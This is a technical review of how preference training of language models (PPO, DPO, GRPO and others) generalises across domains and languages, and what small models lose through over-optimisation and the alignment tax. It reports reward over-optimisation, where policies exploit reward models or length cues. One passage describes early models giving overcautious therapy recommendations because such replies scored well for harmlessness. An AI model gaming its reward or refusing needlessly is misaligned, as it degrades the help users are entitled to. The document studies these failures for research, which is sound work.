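Until 2023, researchers had mostly tested preference-trained models on the kind of prompts used in training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with PPO on models built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained one pair of models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They trained another pair to follow instructions and tested them on AlpacaEval's prompts and a set of multi-step requests, such as listing what belongs in a first-aid kit and explaining why each item matters. GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers.

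The PPO models beat the SFT models on every test, whether the inputs were familiar or not. But a model can do better on unfamiliar inputs simply because it was already better on familiar ones, so Kirk and colleagues also measured the generalisation gap, the fall in win rate from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. The gap was about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, but much smaller for the PPO model on the multi-step requests.

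The PPO models also wrote less varied text than the SFT model. When they summarised the same post repeatedly, their summaries were more alike in wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty lowered both variety and quality, though one might expect it to restore some variety.

An appendix repeats the summarisation test on OPT models, including four small ones with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers split the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the summaries. For PPO, the generalisation gap shrank as the models grew, so the smallest models' scores dropped most on unfamiliar posts.

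However, each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, and the smallest reward models were no better than guessing. Those with 125 and 350 million parameters identified the preferred summary 48% and 50% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter one was right 54% of the time. Training all its layers instead of the last fifth raised this only to 56%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a small policy from that of a poor reward model. The loss of variety is clearer. On a scale where higher means more varied wording, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model scored 0.13 and the SFT model 0.81.

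### How DPO ranks unfamiliar responses

A policy trained with DPO can also act as a reward model, because $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the implicit reward, scores any response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference pairs, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

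The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the ordinary model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Lin and colleagues then tested Gemma-2B, changing one thing at a time. In one test, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries. In another, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used versions of Llama-3-8B to generate new responses. The implicit reward did worse than the ordinary reward model in both. The second test is relevant to on-policy training, where the responses change as the policy does.

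The difference also affected what the model wrote. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. The researchers then ran two more rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses to other prompts. The win rate reached 11.13% when the policy's own implicit reward ranked those responses, and 13.86% when a separate reward model did. Chance could account for part of a 2.7-point difference on 805 prompts, but this is direct evidence from a 2-billion-parameter model that a separate reward model helps. A developer who samples from a small model has reason to train one instead of reusing the policy's own scores.

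The reason for the gap is less clear. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* points out that the two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and underlying network, and differ only in how they compute the reward. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes that fitting the DPO objective takes more capacity because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. If so, the gap should be wider for smaller models, but two sizes of Gemma are too few to establish that trend.

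### Three changes of domain

A model that ranks unfamiliar responses badly may still write well in an unfamiliar domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the writing of models trained with SFT and five preference methods (DPO, ORPO, PPO, KTO and GRPO) in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. GRPO is similar to PPO but has no value network, because it compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

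Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, both above the small range, were trained with LoRA and tested on a different domain. Models trained on Reddit posts were tested on news articles, those trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and those trained on harmful requests about cybercrime were tested on requests about violence and physical harm. GPT-5-nano compared the summaries and answers with human-written references. For the harmful requests, the measure was the number of responses that OpenAI's moderation service didn't flag as unsafe.

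The table gives Llama's win rates in summarisation. The last column shows how much 16 summaries of the same news article differ in meaning, and higher numbers mean more variety. "Teacher" means Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Training | Reddit | News | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | not reported |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 0.46 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.87 | 58.09 | 0.24 |
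| SFT, then PPO on Reddit | 44.30 | 59.69 | 0.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.57 | 58.78 | 0.35 |
| SFT on teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.41 | 44.15 | not reported |
| SFT and DPO on teacher's Reddit summaries | 90.52 | 62.88 | not reported |
| SFT on teacher's news summaries | 95.70 | 83.37 | 0.07 |
| SFT and DPO on teacher's news summaries | 95.79 | 78.50 | 0.07 |

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO, PPO and GRPO had win rates within 2 points of one another on news, each at least 22 points above the SFT model. The paper concludes that DPO and other methods that train on fixed data over-specialise, because DPO's win rate fell by 32 points between Reddit and news while GRPO's fell by 4. But DPO's fell further because it had done so well on Reddit. Its gain over SFT was 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so about three-quarters of it carried over. KTO and ORPO did worse on news,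 so the objective made some difference.

The cooking questions were a smaller change, and most methods did about as well on them as on engineering questions. On the harmful requests, SFT on cybercrime data improved safety only slightly for violence. KTO without SFT did much better, raising OLMo's safety score from 36% to 75% on cybercrime and from 48% to 76% on violence, so here too roughly three-quarters of the gain carried over. The score counts only responses that aren't flagged, so a model could score 100% by refusing every request.

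The choice of adaptation data often mattered more than the choice among DPO, PPO and GRPO. A model can't learn what belongs in a news summary from preference pairs about Reddit posts, whichever objective is used. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries cut the SFT model's gap from 23.5 points to about 4. The order of the stages also mattered. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave a win rate of 56.40% on news, compared with 35.22% in the reverse order. Training on news and then running DPO on the Reddit pairs gave 56.82% on news, and adding a round of Reddit SFT before the same DPO stage raised that to 65.56%.

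### Testing the best result

The highest scores came from pseudo-labelling, which needs no human judgements in the new domain. The teacher wrote three responses to each prompt in that domain, and the researchers marked all three as chosen and the human-written original as rejected. On news, this produced the 83.37% and 78.50% in the table. On cooking questions, Llama's win rate rose to between 72% and 76%, compared with about 60% for the other approaches. A tenth of the teacher's news data worked about as well as all of it.

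The study's measure of success strongly favours this method. Training marks the teacher's text as better than the human reference, and the judge then compares the student's text with human references from the same dataset. In a check on 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's text to the reference 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would therefore win about 96% of its news comparisons. SFT on human summaries was likely to do worse from the start, because even a perfect imitation would be indistinguishable from the references and win only about 50% of the time.

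The judge's preference may still reflect better quality, since the news references are clipped highlights strung together and many readers could prefer the teacher's connected prose. But the study's human evaluation covered only the engineering and cooking answers, so no human ratings confirm the result for news.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the domain of the teacher's data, citing that DPO on the teacher's news summaries scored 15.6 points higher on news than DPO on its Reddit summaries. The Reddit column in the table casts doubt on this explanation, because SFT on the teacher's news summaries had a win rate of 95.70% on Reddit, while SFT on its Reddit summaries had only 72.41%. The amount of data is unlikely to explain this gap, since a tenth of the news data still gave 92.75% on Reddit. The teacher's news summaries may have been longer or more detailed, which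 LLM judges tend to reward, and the reported win rates are not adjusted for length.

The result also came mainly from distillation rather than preference comparisons. SFT on the teacher's news summaries beat SFT plus DPO by almost 5 points. After SFT on the teacher's responses to requests about violence, OLMo's safety score for such requests was 95.64%, and adding DPO lowered it to 63.14%.

Summaries became much less varied after training on the teacher's data. Sixteen summaries of one article were nearly identical in meaning after SFT alone, so DPO can't be the cause. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the same teacher, at 0.22 and 0.25. Low variety may not matter to someone who wants one summary, but summaries of different articles were also alike. Summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses", then gave what the author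 argues or describes and what the article recommends. About 10% of the student's summaries followed this pattern, close to the teacher's 10.5% and far above the 0.2% of human references. A judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect this repetition.

### How far to trust the judge

To check GPT-5-nano as a judge, Karouzos and colleagues showed volunteers 60 pairs of answers in each of two domains, engineering and cooking, with three volunteers per domain. The judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62 to 80% of the pairs. Averaging its figures gives 71% for engineering and 72% for cooking. The volunteers agreed with each other on an average of 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs. The judge therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other in engineering, and slightly less well in cooking.

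Raw agreement makes both look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One volunteer agreed with the judge on 80% of the cooking pairs, but kappa was only 0.30, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Across the six comparisons between a volunteer and the judge, three in each domain, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. Among the volunteers themselves it averaged 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking, so there was little human consensus for the judge to match.

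Random disagreement does limited harm to a comparison of models. Suppose the judge matches users on 75% of pairs and its errors favour neither side. A model that users prefer 70% of the time then scores

$$0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

or 60%. Errors of this kind shrink the differences between models but leave their order alone. A consistent bias can change the order.

Changing the judge's instructions reversed the ranking of two models in the cooking test. Under the standard instructions, a Llama model trained with SFT and DPO on engineering data won 61.45% of comparisons, while one whose SFT data also included cooking won 58.80%. The researchers then told the judge to look for a culinary voice and penalise engineering jargon. The first model fell to 57.62% and the second rose to 60.94%. One engineering-trained model had answered a question about vegetables under a roast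 turkey by explaining how they stop fat from smoking and starting oven fires. Whether that is a good answer depends on the reader, and the gap between engineering and cooking scores was small partly because the standard instructions didn't penalise such answers for their engineering style.

Human labels also complicate the earlier results from Kirk and colleagues. GPT-4 agreed with existing human labels on 71.7% of Reddit summaries and 65.5% of news summaries, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in a small test on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8%, while people preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. With so few articles, the difference may be partly due to chance, but these labels don't support PPO's lead on news.

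None of these checks involved a new population of users. Neither volunteers without cooking expertise nor a second LLM judge can show whether cooks would like the answers.

### From English to seventeen languages

In at least one task, reducing toxic output, the gains from preference training small models in English carried over to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in versions for 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. In the table, the toxicity rate is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic, according to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language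 model, so a higher value suggests less fluent writing.

| Model | Toxicity rate before | Toxicity rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
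| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

The two small models improved most, but their size may not be the reason. The researchers trained all the weights in the small models, but for the larger ones they used LoRA on quantised weights, changing less than 2% of the parameters. The small models also lost more fluency. Higher learning rates also reduced toxicity further and made the writing less fluent, so the small models may have improved more because their training was stronger.

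Li and colleagues also examined why English data helped in other languages. Part of each layer in these models computes a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Each neuron $j$ responds to a pattern in the input $x$ with strength $a_j(x)$ and adds a vector $v_j$ that makes certain words more likely. The researchers found neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. DPO on English text weakened these responses, which reduced toxicity wherever the same neurons were involved.

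If this account is right, transfer should be weaker where the model represents a language differently from English. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and the researchers suggest that these languages were poorly aligned with English because the model had too little pretraining text in them. Transfer also correlated strongly with bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a sentence can be matched with its translation using the model's internal representations. A developer can run that test before paying for preference labels in another language.

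The result may not hold for preferences in general, because toxicity often shows in individual words and the continuations were only 20 tokens long. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to other languages, including Chinese, and preference training mostly on English harmed question answering in other languages. In summarisation, by contrast, English reward models helped in other languages. Li and colleagues tested wider abilities after training in only one model, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, and its scores hardly changed in four languages.

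### An experiment at 3 billion parameters and below

For models of up to 3 billion parameters, these studies cover summaries scored by a reward model, the ranking of unfamiliar responses, and toxicity in other languages. None of them includes human ratings of whether a small model's responses had improved in a new domain.

A suitable experiment would use one model family at about 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model would go through SFT and then DPO on the Reddit pairs. A second version would use GRPO with one fixed reward model for all sizes, so that a small policy wouldn't also have a poor reward model. Judges would compare each trained model with its own SFT starting point rather than with references that also served as rejected responses. The test material would be new Reddit posts, news articles and posts in another language. The judges should include two LLMs from different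 developers and people who hadn't labelled any of the training data.

If a model beat its starting point 65% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news, it would be 15 points above an even split on Reddit and 10 on news, so two-thirds of the gain would have carried over. With 300 human comparisons per test, each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell 60% from 50%. Testing DPO alone at four model sizes on three tests would need 3,600 labels, or $3,600 at $1 each. Comparing the sizes with one another would take more labels and several random seeds. If the share of the gain that carried over fell steadily from 7 billion parameters to 0.5 billion, with both human and LLM judges, that would be good evidence that small models learn narrower preferences.

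## What small models lose when preference training goes too far

Preference training can damage the quality it was meant to improve (over-optimisation) or other abilities (the alignment tax). Small models could be more prone to both, since they have fewer parameters in which to learn new behaviour without overwriting the old. Much of the evidence supports this, but most of it comes from comparisons of models that differed in more than size.

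### Early signs of a size effect

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters before and after preference training. They compared the models' average scores on seven standard tests, such as trivia and common-sense reasoning. When the prompt contained no worked examples, small models scored lower after preference training, a loss the researchers called severe, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher. With worked examples in the prompt, the two large models scored about the same as before.

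Size may not explain the whole difference. People had mostly compared responses written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference data was much closer to the largest model's writing than to a small model's. Preference training also narrows the range of responses a model gives, and a test that accepts only one format can then penalise it for answering in another. Either problem could have hurt the small models more.

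The reward models showed a similar pattern. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. This is consistent with small networks having less capacity to learn two objectives at once.

### Quality rises, then falls

Over-optimisation is easy to see in extreme cases. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because overcautious responses scored well for harmlessness. Finding the point where quality starts to fall is harder because it takes many judgements.

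Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. They treated its scores as the true quality and used its choices to train other, mostly much smaller, reward models. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then trained against those. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, the true score followed

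$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ sets how quickly quality rises at first and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4. Quality then peaks at a KL divergence of 20, and by about 150 the model is no better than it was before training. If $b$ is 0.5, the peak comes at a KL divergence of only 7.4 and is about a quarter lower.

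With the same reward model, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the smaller policy did not over-optimise sooner. Reward model size mattered more, since larger reward models led to better true scores.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces the same hump-shaped curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset. Lowering $\beta$ let the models move further from the reference model, and with all three losses the win rate rose and then fell as they did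 so. Most runs with a low $\beta$ did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

At the same settings, Pythia-1B moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, had a lower win rate, and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once with every loss tested. Pythia-6.9B over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. IPO's loss is $(m-1)^2$, where $m$ is the reward margin, so it rises again once the margin passes 1. SLiC's loss is flat beyond that point, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO, so removing the incentive for a larger margin evidently isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation.

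The Pythia results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters. A likely explanation is that a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also less accurate at scoring responses. Lin and colleagues' results with Gemma-2B, where a separate reward model helped, are consistent with this explanation.

### Length as a shortcut

One reason small models over-optimise sooner may be that they rely on simpler features of the data, such as the length of a response. To measure this, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from each DPO model and fitted a line through the origin:

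$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

The left side is how much more likely training has made the response, $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, $\gamma$ is the change per token, and $\epsilon$ is the part that length doesn't account for. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the left side that length accounts for. $R^2$ was clearly higher for Pythia-1B than for the two larger models.

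Almost any trained model would show some link with length, because a longer response has more tokens over which a change in log-probability can build up. A model that had drifted further could therefore show a stronger link without having learned to favour long responses. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because the link was also stronger in runs with a tighter penalty, where the models had drifted less.

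Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation. When researchers added a length penalty to DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the win rate still rose and then fell, and over-optimisation may even have become worse. The model must have been exploiting other features too, so a developer who monitors only response length could miss the decline.

### Later tests from 135 million to 8 billion parameters

Later work supports the early peak but makes the effect of model size less clear. In a follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar trade-off between KL divergence and win rate on Gemma-2-2B with a dialogue dataset. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) tracked DPO for five passes over about 73,000 preference pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback. Two LLM judges compared each model's responses with those it gave before preference training,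 so a length-controlled win rate of 50% means no change. The researchers also averaged each model's accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The table compares the DPO checkpoint with the best accuracy and the one with the best win rate at each size.

| Model | Most accurate: accuracy | Most accurate: win rate | Most preferred: accuracy | Most preferred: win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
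| SmolLM2-135M | 33.05 | 6.21 | 32.79 | 16.29 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 36.62 | 57.06 | 35.00 | 71.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.67 | 46.57 | 43.74 | 51.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.19 | 64.01 | 57.40 | 64.53 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the most preferred checkpoint over the most accurate one lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and even that checkpoint was preferred only about as often as the starting model. For SmolLM2-360M, the same choice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but raised the win rate by almost 15 points. The most accurate Llama-3-8B checkpoint already had nearly the best win rate, so there was little trade-off between the two.

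Guessing would score about 29% on these ten tests, so the raw figures understate how much the small models lost. The models with 360 million and 1 billion parameters each lost about a fifth of their accuracy above chance, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6%. SmolLM2-135M had little accuracy above chance to lose, and DPO made its responses worse at every setting. These results suggest that small models lose more, but the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA and updated all the weights of the others, so LoRA may have limited its loss.

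Further training often made the models worse. With $\beta$ at 0.01, SmolLM2-360M's win rate fell from 71.8% after the first pass to 53.2% after the fifth, and Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 44.7% to 11.8%.

Najafi and Fyshe also propose a method of their own, MMPO, which they found far more stable. The reason appears to be that it ignores the rejected response. In their published code, the loss is

$$-\log\left(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\right) - \log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

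where each $s$ is a response's log-probability under the policy plus a constant calculated from the reference model. Since $\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ equals $s_w - \log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, the logarithms of the sum cancel and the loss is just $-s_w$. Minimising that is ordinary SFT on the chosen responses. The setting $\beta$ affects only the constants, which explains why changing it made almost no difference.

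Their comparison is therefore between DPO and additional SFT. SFT did better on the smallest models, with a win rate of 68% on SmolLM2-135M and 67% on Llama-3.2-1B, where DPO's best results were 16% and 51%, and it lost no more accuracy than DPO did. On Llama-3-8B, DPO was slightly better on both measures. Imitation may suit small models here because most of the chosen responses came from much stronger models.

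The effects of training settings can also be mistaken for effects of model size. The Pythia experiments used the same learning rate for all three models, but Viano and colleagues found that the best settings for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters could be very different from those for SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion. Unsuitable settings may therefore have caused some of Pythia-1B's problems.

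A loss that works at one model size may not work at another. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training algorithms in about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that their ranking reversed with size. Variants of the DPO loss differed by only about 1 point, while broader training approaches differed by about 10. IPO's good result on Pythia-6.9B is therefore weak evidence that it would suit a model with 1 billion parameters.

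### How the margin grows while the chosen response gains nothing

When DPO makes the chosen response less likely, as in the second version of the blue-sky example, researchers call it likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm makes it easier to widen the margin by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the chosen one's. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.010. Raising the chosen response's probability by 0.005 adds $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, to the difference in log-probability, while lowering the rejected one's by 0.005 adds $\log 2$, or 0.69. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.005 to 0.0001 adds another 3.9. The margin has no upper limit because the rejected response's probability can keep falling towards zero, whereas the chosen response's probability can't exceed 1.

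The lost probability can end up on a response that isn't in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, in which one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 0.5 therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 0.01 and leaves 0.98 for C, which no labeller saw.

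In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced displacement using a single prompt with two one-token responses, such as "No" and "Never". The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When the two tokens were similar in meaning, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. So if both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO could make the model more likely to comply.

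Displacement also affects responses outside the training data and tends to continue once it starts. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell on a test set. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues tracked individual chosen responses for four passes over the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three.

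However, a falling probability is not always a bad sign. Developers usually run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so the reference model already favours them, and almost any large change will make them less likely on average. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate rose at first while the chosen responses lost probability, and it fell only later. This mechanism also doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can't by itself explain why small models would lose more.

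### A 30-point loss on a task outside the preference data

The most detailed measurement of the alignment tax in a small model comes from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), a November preprint by an independent researcher. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about company filings, first with SFT and then with a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and adds an SFT term on the chosen responses. LoRA changed only 0.034% of the parameters.

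The 647 preference pairs were synthetic. In 447 of them, the chosen response was a detailed answer of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without numbers or dates. The other 200 contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on 160 questions for each of three tasks. In extraction, the model had to return a company's stock symbol, a section and a date. In tool calling, it had to name the right tool and supply its inputs. In routing, it had to assign a question to one of five categories by writing only the category's label. The preference pairs included tool calls but neither of the other tasks.

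| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | Range over eight seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Yuan decided in advance to count a task as preserved only if the data ruled out a change of 5 points or more. Extraction met this standard. Tool calls narrowly missed it because one of the two confidence intervals reached −5.31, and routing failed with every seed. In routing, the model often invented labels that looked valid, such as one built from the words "total revenues", the year and the quarter. It also chose the wrong valid label more often as training went on.

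Strict scoring can also make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has. Partway through training, the model began to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. At that point, its extraction score was 61.6% when an exact match was required and 98.8% when both forms were accepted.

Over 96% of the reward margin came from making rejected responses less likely, while the chosen ones stayed close to their starting probability. The average margin reached about 7. Since $\beta$ was 0.5, that corresponds to a difference of

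$$\frac{7}{0.5} = 14$$

in log-probability per token. Because the chosen responses barely moved, nearly all of it was a fall in the rejected ones, whose probability per token dropped by a factor of about $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million. In the example about the blue sky, the rejected response lost 7 over 28 tokens, or 0.25 per token, which is a factor of only 1.3.

The factor of 1.2 million holds only for the 4-bit version of the model that Yuan used for training. When Yuan attached the same trained weights to the original 16-bit model, the margin was about 3, which gives a factor of about 400. For the pairs that differed in style, one measurement was up to 3.4 times the other. A developer who stops training a quantised model at a certain margin should therefore measure the margin in the same format every time.

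Yuan doesn't claim that suppressing the rejected responses caused the loss in routing. The SFT term trained the model to write long answers, which could itself have harmed a task that needs a single label, and Yuan didn't do a run without it. Yuan also tested only one model, on synthetic pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. The results show that a 4-billion-parameter model can lose one skill while keeping a similar one, but not that a larger model would have lost less.

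### What each remedy can do

In the Pythia experiments, raising $\beta$ reliably kept the models closer to where they started. A very low $\beta$ is clearly risky for a small model. On Llama-3.2-1B, Najafi and Fyshe found that DPO collapsed at $\beta = 0.01$ but reached 51.4% at $\beta = 0.05$. But a higher $\beta$, which penalises drift more strongly, may only slow training down. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, true quality depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the penalty, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier.

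A more selective penalty could do better. Pipano and colleagues use a loss that pushes a chosen response's probability up more strongly as it falls. Among chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling with this loss, compared with 99.63% under DPO. This reduces displacement but doesn't necessarily preserve the model's other skills.

Early stopping saves computation and preserves quality, as long as the developer can tell when to stop. Training statistics are a poor guide to this. Within each Pythia size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Najafi and Fyshe initially chose $\beta$ by that share, which led them to 0.01 for every model, including the one that collapsed. Developers need to compare actual responses from several checkpoints, including some from the first quarter of the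 data. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

Stopping early would have helped Yuan's model only partly. When the margin first reached 1, routing had already fallen from 93.75% to 81.6%. Tool calls were at 93.9%, slightly worse than at the end of training. Yuan started at the full learning rate, without the usual gradual increase, which may explain some of the early damage.

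Razin and colleagues suggest countering displacement with an SFT term, which directly opposes the fall in the chosen response's probability. In Yuan's experiment, routing fell by 30 points even though the chosen responses stayed near their starting probability. An SFT term on the chosen responses therefore can't be relied on to protect skills that those responses don't exercise. It would make more sense to add examples of the skills themselves, here questions with the correct routing labels. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar when they mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning to limit the loss of other abilities.

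Weight averaging repairs a model after training. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, had become worse at handling long texts by the end of its preference stage. Hugging Face traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage that taught the model to reason, so it was not purely an alignment tax, although the preference data may have contributed because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The developers averaged several checkpoints from the preference stage, then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long texts:

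$$\theta = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{preference}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{earlier}}$$

A weight of 0.50 in the preference-trained model and 0.40 in the earlier one becomes 0.49 in the combined model. Combining the models this way restored the base model's score on RULER, a test of long texts, for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

The method needs no further training, and a developer can try several mixtures in an afternoon. But it works only if a compatible checkpoint still has the missing skill, and Hugging Face didn't publish how much of the preference gain was lost in the mixture. Anyone training a small model should keep the SFT checkpoint and measure both the win rate and the lost skill for each mixture.
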